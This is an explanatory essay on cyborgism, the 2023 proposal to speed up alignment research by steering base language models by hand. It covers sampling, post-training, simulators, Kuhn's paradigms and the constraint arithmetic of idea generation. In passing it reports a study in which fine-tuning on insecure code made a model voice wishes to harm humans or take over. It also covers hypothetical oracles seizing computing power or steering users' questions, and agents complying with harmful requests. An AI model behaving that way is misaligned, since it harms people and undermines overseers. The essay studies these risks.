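# Cyborgism: the argument for speeding up alignment research with human-steered base models

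## Base models, chat models, agents and alignment research

Cyborgism is a strategy for using language models, the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to speed up research on making artificial intelligence safe. Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus set it out in *Cyborgism*, a long post published on the web forum LessWrong in February 2023. Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture had coined the name. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which AI research assistants would do more and more of the safety work while people supervised. Dupuis and janus instead proposed that a person take a base model, a language model not yet turned into a chatbot, and steer its output by hand, so closely that the model served as an extension of that person's own thinking. They hoped this would speed up safety research more than it sped up the building of stronger AI.

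### Predicting the next token

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text, usually a whole word and sometimes part of one. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the remaining 81% spread over thousands of other tokens.

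To produce text, a program has to pick one of the possible next tokens. Most programs sample, which means they draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Always taking the most likely token would give the same text every time for a given prompt, and that text tends to be dull and repetitive. If the program draws "participants", it adds the word to the prompt, runs the model on the longer text and draws again, and the sentence might become "The study found that participants who slept badly remembered fewer words." If it first draws "women", the sentence might become "The study found that women waited longer than men for a diagnosis." Each later prediction depends on all the words before it, so one draw can change the subject of the whole document. Running the same prompt twenty times can give twenty different texts, and cyborgism relies on a person choosing among them.

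A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

If the three words above were the whole vocabulary, the effect would be this:

| Next word | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| participants | 51.2% | 42.1% | 37.6% |
| women | 28.8% | 31.6% | 32.6% |
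| men | 20.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% |

A low temperature makes the most likely next token even more likely, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. In a real vocabulary, a high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of absurd tokens, so text generated at very high temperatures becomes incoherent. Barolo suggests values of 0.3 to 0.7 for work that needs consistency, such as sorting documents into categories, and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploring possibilities.

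The model learns these probabilities in a training stage called pre-training. Developers feed it trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text continued with "participants", the penalty would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.5; if it continued with "men", the penalty would be −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

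Training a model to predict text produces more than a glorified autocomplete because good prediction is hard. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of the AI company Anthropic give the example of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. They argue that a model must have learned the method of long multiplication to predict the rest accurately. Developers call a model trained only to predict text a base model.

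### From base model to chat model

A base model continues documents, and it treats a question or an instruction as more text to continue. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. This is the sort of text that surrounds such a sentence on the web. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had further training, answered in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and giving his dates in office.

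That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which teach it the question-and-answer format. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and an optimisation procedure then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Lambert sees this stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules. The third and newest part applies reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding.

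All three change the numbers inside the model, and therefore the probabilities from which the program draws. Given the prompt about 2006, the model is now very likely to produce a short factual reply and very unlikely to digress on plant breeding. Dupuis and janus think this shift also narrows the range of output a researcher can get from a model.

Most people have never used a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, and they use it as a finished product. The report distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers who publish their models for download often include the base version, as the makers of the Olmo 3 family did, but a base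 model does not act as a chat assistant.

A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. As Marks and colleagues describe, one writes the prompt as a transcript of a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, and lets the model continue from where the assistant's next reply belongs. Researchers did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model is still predicting text, but the prompt has made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

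### Agents, genies and oracles

Well before language models could do any of this, writers on AI risk such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom tried to reason about future systems by sorting them into types. Dupuis and janus adopt Scott Alexander's summary of the scheme from his blog Astral Codex Ten. An agent has a built-in goal and pursues it without further human help, like an AI built to stop global warming that acts on its own. A genie follows orders. Told to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, it does so and then waits for the next order. An oracle only answers questions. Asked how best to stop global warming, it returns a plan, and the person who asked decides whether to act on it.

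Dupuis and janus use the term "autonomous agent" for an AI system that one can model well as having goals or preferences, and that selects actions to reach them with limited human assistance. The definition concerns how to describe the system's behaviour usefully, and leaves open whether the system has anything like an inner life. There are many other definitions, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, does not choose among them. It looks for a combination of properties: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do it, its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation, and it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective.

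A model that predicts tokens can act when other software carries out the instructions it writes. Barolo gives the example of the question "What's the weather today in Vienna?" A model on its own has no access to current weather data, so developers train it to respond to such questions with a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, here a weather service and the word "Vienna". An ordinary program reads this text, calls the service and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. If this process runs in a loop, and the model also has a web browser, a memory file and a way to run code, the system can search, read the results, try another approach and stop when the task is complete. Engineers call the software around the model scaffolding.

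The products companies now sell as "AI agents" work this way. They take their goals from a user, typically in plain language, and wait when they finish, so the old scheme would class many of them as genies. How much they do between human instructions matters more than this label. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

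### Simulators and simulacra

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, janus argued that base models fit none of these types. A base model has no built-in goals about the world its text describes, such as stopping global warming. It follows instructions poorly, and it may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. janus proposed calling it a simulator, and calling the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

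On janus's account, a trained model is like the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam just as they govern a falling stone, but the goal of passing belongs only to the student. The model is likewise a fixed rule, which turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. Sampling a token and adding it to the text moves the text forward one step, as physics moves the world from one moment to the next. A detective in a story the model is producing may have plans and beliefs, and with the next prompt the same rule may produce a murderer with opposite plans.

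Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave the distinction between simulator and simulacra an academic treatment in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a user interface. The simulacra, or characters, exist only through the simulator. One practical consequence is that an answer mainly reflects what the character knows. Alexander retells a story from janus about a user who asked a model a question and got a foolish answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was the same both times, but the second prompt implied a different kind of speaker.

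The idea also applies to chat models. In a view that Alexander credits to the blogger nostalgebraist, and that Marks and colleagues develop at length, the assistant in a chat window is itself a simulacrum, a character that post-training has made overwhelmingly likely to appear. People disagree about how far post-training leaves the underlying simulator intact and whether a base model really lacks aims of its own, but the terms "simulator" and "simulacrum" can be used without settling either question.

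### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including future systems too capable for people to catch their mistakes or deceptions. Dupuis and janus have in mind the worst case, which they call disempowerment, where humanity loses control of its long-term future to one or more powerful agents. Many engineers use "alignment" more narrowly, for the post-training that turns a base model into a polite assistant. Such an assistant may be a step towards the larger aim, but alignment researchers disagree about how big a step.

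Some of the work is conceptual or theoretical. In *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom asks whether an oracle would be safer than an agent, and worries that a system whose goal is to answer questions well might try to seize more computing power to answer them better. A researcher working on that problem might try to precisely define an oracle that would not raise this worry, or to show that no useful system could meet the definition. This work uses definitions, arguments and sometimes proofs, and there may be no experiment to run.

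Interpretability researchers often look inside a trained model for the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, then check that the model uses it. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues, who found patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were strongly active on texts in which people displayed those traits. That alone showed only a correlation, but when they injected the patterns while the model was producing an assistant's replies, the replies took on the matching trait.

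Researchers also run experiments in which they change a model's training data and see what else changes in its behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a chat model to respond to simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. In another experiment, the training data had the same insecure code but the user explicitly asked for it, and the wider bad behaviour did not appear. Since the code was the same in both cases, the comparison suggests that the model generalises from the kind of character the training examples imply.

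Dupuis and janus define capabilities research as research that directly improves what AI systems can do and so brings closer the training and deployment of more powerful autonomous agents. Examples include larger training runs, more efficient network designs, and the reinforcement learning on checkable problems that has made recent models much better at mathematics and code.

Some work is hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities research. RLHF made models less likely to produce harmful text, and researchers valued it for that. It also made ChatGPT's success possible, and Lambert credits it with a modest gain in capabilities. Dupuis and janus count only direct improvements as capabilities research. Their definition would exclude a safety finding that later helps a company build a better product, even though that finding might bring powerful agents closer.

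## The 2023 argument, premise by premise

### From a text game to Loom

In the summer of 2020, the only public way to use GPT-3, OpenAI's new base model, was AI Dungeon, a text game in which the model narrates an adventure and the player types what to do next. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, another writer's introduction to a collection of janus's work, an old friend from high school introduced janus to GPT-3. janus was soon spending hours a day with it. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus recalls dropping the game's turn-taking and letting the model write at length, with small edits and many retries. The results were chaotic at first, and historical scenes quickly slid into surrealism, science fiction or horror. When the original characters and period survived, it was largely because janus kept retrying, cutting or editing any continuation that damaged them, a habit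 that later became the method of cyborgism.

AI Dungeon was badly suited to choosing among many continuations. Each retry took about 15 seconds, and the first continuation was usually far worse than the best janus could get by retrying. Often several continuations of the same passage seemed worth following, but the game kept only one. janus saved the others in linked documents, then in a tree on a drawing app, and finally built a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The writing improved so much that janus half believed the company had switched to a stronger model. It had not, though the size of the improvement is janus's own judgment.

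In one of these stories, a character broke off a fight to describe a loom that wove possible futures into a single history. janus branched the story, had another character ask about the loom, and got an operating manual for it. After gaining direct access to GPT-3, janus built a real version, called Loom. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, janus also came to see language models as generators of many possible worlds. The academic paper *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) set out the same view and described a branching interface for writing fiction with GPT-3.

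The idea of using such models for alignment research is also older than the 2023 post. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) released an open base model with 20 billion parameters and listed ways language models might help alignment researchers. They thought "coherent agent" described these models poorly, because the goals in their output change and conflict with one another depending on the prompt. Such a model could still help researchers brainstorm alignment ideas faster, help with writing, or even generate whole papers for people to review. It might also lack the incentive to manipulate people that worried earlier writers on oracles, since nobody trains a base model directly to give accurate answers. Black and colleagues did not see this as a long-term solution, and they warned that it could speed up capabilities research too. Leahy was one of four contributors to their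 discussion of alignment. Cyborgism kept the brainstorming but rejected having a model write papers by itself.

Leahy's company, Conjecture, formed in March 2022, and janus's post on simulators became its most visible conceptual work. *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (Conjecture, 2022) reported that the post had been popular, but that experienced alignment researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models did not find it helpful. The company judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and that the field would have to move much faster than ordinary science because time was short. It planned a new agenda that included research tools. *Cyborgism* appeared three months later.

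### Steering a model by choosing

janus calls the technique manual iterative rejection sampling. It goes like this:

1. The person writes an opening that makes a useful continuation likely. janus seldom asks the model a question, and instead puts the idea into a story, a comment thread, an instruction manual or a set of quotations.
2. The program generates several continuations from the same point. janus typically generates fewer than 5, but goes to 100 or more in some situations, stopping when one is good enough.
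3. The person keeps one continuation and may edit it. janus's additions are often half a sentence or a single word.
4. The person picks the next place to branch, usually no more than a paragraph further on, and starts again from there.

Suppose a researcher is working on Bostrom's worry about oracles that seize computing power. She prompts a base model with an invented forum thread in which someone proposes giving the oracle a fixed amount of computation for each question, and she begins the reply with "The trouble is". Of the model's five continuations, one repeats Bostrom, one drifts to the price of computer chips, one praises the proposal and one disputes the word "oracle". The fifth raises the idea that the oracle could phrase its answers so that people ask easier questions next time. She keeps that one, deletes its final sentence, types "Which means that" and generates five more. She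 decides what the reply is about while writing very little of it.

Each choice conveys little information, at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, when a person picks from five continuations and about 6.6 bits when they pick from 100. The choices add up because each continuation starts from the text the person has kept. A full tree with five branches at each of ten points would contain 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different ten-paragraph texts. A person who chooses at every point reads 50 paragraphs and extends only one path through that tree. janus's largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

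Loom is meant to make this less laborious. It shows the text as a tree, lets the user generate more from any point in it, and can colour each token by the probability the model gave it. Dupuis and janus argue that the user can cut off a branch as soon as the model makes a mistake or loses the thread, and can learn how the model tends to behave by reading many continuations of one prompt. This familiarity matters because their definition of a cyborg requires specialised tools, a deep feel for the model and some ability to predict what it will do. Someone who treats the model as a genie, giving an order and waiting for the result, needs none of these, and Dupuis and janus want the opposite.

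If a model makes up a different history in each branch, choosing a branch also decides which history is true in the invented world from then on. This is why janus could deliberately use hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact, which anyone who wanted a reliable assistant would try to remove.

### Four flaws as strengths

Dupuis and janus compare AI research assistants to the first cars, which were carriages with an engine in place of the horse. They think people who want such an assistant are likewise keeping the existing research process and replacing some of the humans in it. GPT-3 was a bad research assistant in four ways, and they argue that each weakness is useful to someone steering the model.

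| Weakness in an assistant | Where it comes from | Use to a person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| It does not pursue a goal | It continues a document according to patterns in its training data, and small changes to the text can send it elsewhere | It will take up any line of thought and does not resist a change of direction |
| It loses the thread of a long text | It can take in only a limited stretch of text, and its own mistakes make further mistakes more likely | It can look at a problem afresh whenever the person replaces the text in front of it |
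| It is not anchored in the real world | It knows about the present situation only what the prompt contains | It can take on many characters and reason from false or impossible assumptions |
| Its quality varies widely | It draws each token at random, and errors build up | Its best outputs can be surprising and good even when most are poor |

The last row depends on the goal. A company with a mass-market chatbot wants its worst answers to be as good as possible, because one terrible answer can make the news. A researcher who can discard bad answers cares about the best one in the batch, even if it is rare.

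The other rows are less balanced. A researcher can use a model's tendency to follow any premise with little downside, but its short memory is mostly a drawback. janus's longer texts do not fit into the model's input, so the person has to remember where the argument was going. Dupuis and janus accept this division of labour, in which the human supplies the qualities of an agent and the model supplies wide knowledge, speed and tolerance of tedious work. The model also offers a state of mind that one can save and return to, which no human colleague can.

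### The argument in eight premises

Dupuis and janus state only some of the premises their conclusion needs, and this section also covers the ones they leave unstated.

1. Humanity has little time before it loses control of its future to powerful AI agents.
2. Alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success, and it is short of new ideas.
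3. Base models offer a breadth of ideas and continuations that post-training removes.
4. A researcher can select well from that breadth.
5. Base models have no aims of their own, so the person alone does the steering.
6. The resulting gain in speed is large.
7. Building AI agents to do the research is dangerous, and the help comes too late.
8. The gain favours alignment research over capabilities research.

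The conclusion is that alignment researchers should learn to steer base models by hand and build tools for doing so, while leaving the models as they are.

Dupuis and janus give premise 7, about the danger of agents, the most space, partly to answer OpenAI's 2022 plan for automated research assistants. They argue that the weaknesses in the table are also what separates GPT-3 from a dangerous agent, so anyone who fixes them to get a better assistant is doing capabilities research. The assistant is of little use until the weaknesses are fixed, and once it is good enough to transform research, an agent that threatens humanity is probably close. Automated researchers could therefore help only for a brief period. This last step is a forecast, since it assumes that AI becomes very useful and very dangerous at about the same level of ability.

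"Cyborgism" extends the argument to genies and oracles. A genie needs nearly every skill that an agent needs. An oracle has to break a question into parts, keep track of its reasoning and know current facts. It must also try to answer correctly, which a base model does not do. Dupuis and janus leave open whether a finished oracle would be safe, but they object that building one brings agents closer.

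"Cyborgism" is almost as explicit about premise 5, that only the person steers. It describes thinking as a journey in which an agent's preferences nudge the path at critical points, and the nudges add up. It claims that a base model never makes its prediction less accurate in order to push a text in some direction, so in a cyborg all the nudging comes from the human. It also admits that its ideas about agency are mostly intuition, and that researchers could, without noticing, build a system in which the human is not the source of agency.

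*Cyborgism* supports premise 3, the loss of breadth in post-training, mostly by appeal to experience. It tells readers to spend time generating text with both ChatGPT and the base model, and expects them to see that the chatbot plays one limited character who answers in much the same way each time. It does not deny that RLHF has advantages, but argues that OpenAI needed it to protect a public product and that alignment researchers are under no such pressure.

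Dupuis and janus never argue separately for premise 4, that researchers select well. janus reports that selection and small edits gave surprisingly precise control, but describes this most vividly for fiction, where a reader can tell at once whether a paragraph is good. An alignment researcher may not be able to judge an idea that quickly, a paragraph at a time.

Dupuis and janus present premise 6, the large gain in speed, as a hope. They write that speeding up existing work by some factor would help only so much, and that the greater benefit would come from kinds of thinking nobody can do today. They sketch a route towards this, which they call extremely speculative. People would first learn to use a model as they use their own imagination, for instance to anticipate an absent colleague's objections. Better tools would follow, then models fine-tuned to one person, then groups who share their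 personal models, and finally hardware that feeds brain signals or eye movements into the prompt. Dupuis has since worked with groups in a more conventional way, as co-founder of Mosaic Labs, which is developing a discussion platform called Nexus.

Premise 1 is stronger than anything in the text. Dupuis and janus write that humanity will "eventually" lose control unless people manage to coordinate, but they give no date. They want to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before then, without hastening that loss. That aim makes sense whether the loss is five years away or fifty. A short deadline makes it more urgent, since with decades to spare the field could train more people or wait for safer tools. Conjecture did believe that time was short. But a short deadline also makes the method less practical, because learning to steer takes up more of the remaining time, and janus's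 own intensive period with GPT-3 lasted about six months.

Premise 2, that the field lacks new ideas, departs furthest from what the text says. The word "pre-paradigmatic" occurs only in the passage on dual use, the worry that capabilities researchers would adopt the same tools. There Dupuis and janus describe alignment research as wordier, more philosophical and less in contact with experiment than capabilities research, except in some directions such as interpretability. They agree that the field feels pre-paradigmatic, but they do not say that it therefore needs cyborgs.

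Still, their case needs something like this premise. Wide variation in a tool's output is a drawback in a field whose main difficulty is running experiments correctly, but it is useful where one fresh idea is worth reading through many poor ones. The uses that Dupuis and janus suggest fit the second kind of field: helping a researcher out of unproductive habits of thought, turning a formal argument into an intuitive one, or noticing that a problem resembles another, as a graduate student might when walking past a group of stuck undergraduates. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, soon questioned how much simple AI tools could do for work of this kind.

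Premise 8 is that alignment research would gain more than capabilities research. Dupuis and janus call dual use the weakest part of their plan and say that researchers may have to restrict the tools or abandon the project.

### The evidence from janus's own work

Dupuis and janus concede that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal, and the most detailed anecdote comes from janus, who used base models to explore new framings of alignment, draft forum posts from outlines, and argue with simulations of alignment researchers. Sometimes janus had a model write the comments that a draft might receive on LessWrong. It became a running joke that a collaborator would propose an idea and janus would reply that GPT had suggested it weeks or months before. This is weak evidence that the model was original, because janus had been choosing the branches and so helped shape its ideas.

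*Language Ex Machina*, another text janus posted on LessWrong, is a better example. janus presents it as a demonstration of cyborgism for alignment research that turns into something of a manifesto about halfway through. Generating the tree of text around it helped janus form and articulate several ideas central to the posts on simulators, including some janus had not published. The method did produce concepts here, but by Conjecture's own account, experienced researchers did not get much from the simulator framing, so the example does not show that these were the concepts the field was missing.

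janus's overall verdict in *Cyborgism* was modest. GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and because contributing to alignment is hard in the first place. For technical work such as formalising an idea, the base models were not quite good enough. janus valued the indirect benefits more highly. Months of steering had taught janus how language models behave, and the simulator idea came out of that experience. So did an early account of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. janus wrote about this in 2020, about two years before most researchers took notice.

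These benefits support a narrower claim than the eight premises do, namely that people who spend a long time steering base models come to understand them well. This knowledge is useful to alignment researchers, but some of it, such as chain-of-thought prompting, also improves a model's performance, so it is just as valuable to people building more capable models. janus expected the next generation of models to be significantly more useful for alignment research directly, and thought skill in steering GPT-3 would carry over to them.

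## Pre-paradigmatic research and the need for new ideas

Premise 2 is that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic and short of new ideas. The work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science from whom the term "pre-paradigmatic" comes, gives little support for inferring the second claim from the first. In one of the cases he described most fully, researchers had plenty of ideas but no agreed way to choose among them.

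### Electricity before Franklin

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that a community accepts as the foundation for its later work, such as Newton's *Opticks*. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, he says the achievement has to be impressive enough to win a lasting group of followers from rival approaches and has to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Researchers who share a paradigm rarely argue about fundamentals, and Kuhn calls their work normal science. Before a field has its first paradigm, each writer has to build the subject up from the beginning, and often writes as much for rival schools as about nature.

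Kuhn's example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as fundamental, and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another considered attraction and repulsion equally fundamental. A third group treated electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. All three groups did experiments, and most of their members read one another's work, but each theory explained only part of what they saw. Without a theory, every fact looks equally relevant, and important ones get left out. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the bounce looked mechanical.

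Some of those who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. At least two people developed it independently in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory, although it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that, electricians largely agreed on which experiments were worth doing and built special equipment for them.

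Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have discovered the Leyden jar. The theory that electricity was a fluid fitted many of the known facts badly, but it gave its believers a reason to try bottling electricity. An unusual idea did matter here, but the field already had more theories than it could choose between, and researchers united around one when it explained the jar.

### Who uses the word for alignment

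Dovetail's wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the term to alignment in general because alignment researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. They do agree on a cluster of problems, so Dovetail, which works on the theoretical foundations of agency, frames many of its research questions as searches for definitions. John Wentworth has made a similar case because he thinks even the experts are confused about the fundamentals.

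The best survey evidence comes from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of them found through LessWrong. Respondents generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that its research agendas did not cover the range of plausible approaches well. In written comments, they complained that there was no consensus on strategy and no objective measure of a project's impact. These findings call for some caution because Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise the comments, and their company, AE Studio, looks for neglected approaches. Respondents also predicted quite accurately how their colleagues would rank the main research directions, which is odd for a field in confusion, and they knew the rival schools well, much as Kuhn's electricians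 did.

Few people deny that alignment researchers disagree, but several object to the term "pre-paradigmatic". According to one participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, people who use it do not seem to agree on precisely what it means, and most do not seem to have read Kuhn. *Disagreements about alignment* questions the implication that a clear paradigm will emerge in time, and recommends deliberately working toward agreement by stating each framework's assumptions and trying to break them. Other critics on the same forums point out that Kuhn's theory rests largely on his own case studies, and that alignment researchers want to build something safe, whereas the scientists he studied wanted to explain nature.

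A further objection is that researchers who want to end the pre-paradigmatic stage should pick a problem that several rival schools already consider important and solve it. Franklin's theory won because it explained a device that other electricians also found puzzling. People in the field often conclude instead that they should explain their own frameworks to one another at length.

In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and janus argue that people give capabilities research too much credit when they say good alignment research should eventually look more like it. The mathematics in capabilities research often only sketches an intuition, they write, and progress comes from trying things until one works. Researchers can have benchmarks and fast experiments without understanding why their methods succeed.

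### Interpretability, evaluation and theory in 2026

Interpretability researchers now share tools. *What open source tooling does AI safety research need* (Degen, 2026) says that TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inside of language models, has become fundamental to the subfield. Many researchers also use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of them active at once. They hope that each pattern corresponds to one concept.

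Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to judge their results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that people compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the model's original activity and how few patterns they need. People who search for circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out some task, use other criteria, such as whether the circuit faithfully reproduces the model's behaviour. An improvement on one measure is hard to compare with an improvement on another, and it is still an open question whether explanations of this kind have an objectively right answer.

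*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, fail on all three. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and given them lower priority, according to its publications listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The field's boundaries are also unsettled, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still had to propose a definition of "mechanistic" interpretability.

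Measuring bad behaviour in models is closer to normal science. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception. It scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the model's starting performance and a perfect result. It then checked the best methods with a separate audit of the model's behaviour over many turns of conversation, and on a model 4.5 times larger. For deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic was reporting on its own experiment, and different schools of alignment would disagree about how much we can learn from a good score about far more capable systems. But within the experiment, researchers could compare ideas by their scores without having to argue about which was better.

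Conceptual work has nothing comparable. In a series of LessWrong essays in 2023, Nora Ammann asked what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) was still proposing answers, such as registering predictions in advance and matching the strength of a claim to its evidence. New directions also keep appearing. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) traces 18 directions from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that a few merge into the mainstream while others fade out.

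"Pre-paradigmatic" therefore fits conceptual work well, interpretability in part, and evaluation least, and alignment research has been moving towards the subfields where it fits less well. *What just happened?* (2026) describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic, empirical work that began around the time of OpenAI's founding, and criticises the field for no longer having a widely held definition under which its research is reliably good for the world. In the 2024 survey, researchers were most excited about evaluation and interpretability and least excited about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluation and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable progress, and that they may be a dead end. If so, new ideas matter most in the neglected theoretical work, which is the kind of work Dupuis and janus had in mind. If not, premise 2 now covers a smaller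 part of the field than it did in 2023.

### Does the field need more random ideas?

In March 2023, a month after *Cyborgism* appeared, Wentworth published a LessWrong post about people who hoped to speed up alignment research with weak AI tools. In the post, he imagines them offering him one product after another. When one presents a program that uses a language model to babble random ideas, he replies that the field already has plenty of those.

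A commenter at first called this basically wrong. The commenter argued that the field needed wildly new ideas because it had many similar ones that people were fairly sure would fail, and no paradigm to show which kind would work. It needed them especially if people could test them directly or dismiss them after a short discussion. But the commenter doubted that language models were a good source of such ideas. In a quick trial, ChatGPT responded to a request for truly unique business ideas with slightly wacky versions of existing ones. The commenter suggested that the field might need "randomer" ideas more than it needed a greater number of ideas, and that a crude program combining words at random might supply them better.

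Another commenter objected that real problems have many dimensions, so the number of random attempts needed to solve one grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. The first commenter accepted this, but replied that researchers would then need a focused chain of ideas that started somewhere sufficiently different from the existing ones. The commenter argued that a field without a paradigm should look for more Newtons, while Wentworth's advice seemed suited to finding more Tellers or von Neumanns. The commenter then asked whether Wentworth would prefer a researcher who created a new paradigm or one who helped him with his own work.

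Wentworth thought this was the wrong choice to offer. He wanted people who understood the problems and the constraints on a solution. Among those people, he would prefer someone with a new research programme to someone who joined an existing one, but he thought a new programme was useless without that understanding. Nearly all the ideas from a random idea generator, he argued, would satisfy none of the known constraints and address none of the known obstacles, even in a simplified form. He did agree with the commenter that GPT failed to produce even new bad ideas. The commenter conceded and withdrew the original objection.

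The concession settles less than it seems to, because both of them were talking about random ideas and thought that the language models they knew produced unoriginal ideas. The commenter had tried only ChatGPT, a chat model, while Dupuis and janus make their claim about base models. Wentworth's argument is about how rare good ideas are among random ones, and simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on the numbers assumed.

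### The arithmetic of constraints

A constraint is a condition that any workable proposal has to meet. A proposal for a safe oracle, for example, must not give the oracle a reason to seize more computers or to steer people towards easier questions, and it must leave the oracle useful. Suppose there are ten such constraints, all independent, and a random idea has a one-half chance of meeting each. The chance that it meets all ten is

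(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about one in a thousand. A researcher who could check each idea in a minute would need about 17 hours, on average, to find one that passed. For a serious research problem, this would be a bargain. Wentworth's argument therefore needs either more constraints or constraints that are harder to meet. With twenty, the average search takes 1,048,576 minutes, or two years without sleep. With a hundred, the number of dimensions suggested in the thread, it is hopeless.

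The next table shows how many ideas one would have to examine, on average, to find one that meets every constraint:

| Number of constraints | 50% chance of meeting each | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87 | 8 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4.9 billion | 38,000 |

A better source of ideas makes a large difference. Unlike a random draw from all conceivable ideas, suggestions from a language model trained on the alignment literature might meet many of the constraints that its writers take for granted. But the more closely the suggestions follow the literature, the more they resemble existing ideas. Real constraints are also not independent. Good ideas are more common than the table suggests if an idea that meets one constraint is likely to meet the others, but there may be none if two constraints conflict.

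Steering also changes the sum, because a person who selects as the text develops does not have to wait for a finished idea. Suppose that a researcher generates five continuations at each step, that each step decides one of the ten constraints, and that every continuation again has a one-half chance of meeting it. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, and the chance of getting through all ten steps is

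(31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

She has read 50 paragraphs. If she had read 50 complete random ideas instead, she would have had about a 5% chance of finding one that met all the constraints.

This is a strong reply to the objection about 2ⁿ, and it supports cyborgism more than anything in the 2023 thread does. It works only if the researcher knows the ten constraints, can tell from a paragraph whether an idea meets one, and does not lose progress when a later paragraph violates a constraint already met. Someone who did not know the constraints would do no better than chance. So the method depends on the same understanding that Wentworth asks of researchers, and weak standards of judgment would undermine it.

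### Babble as a nudge

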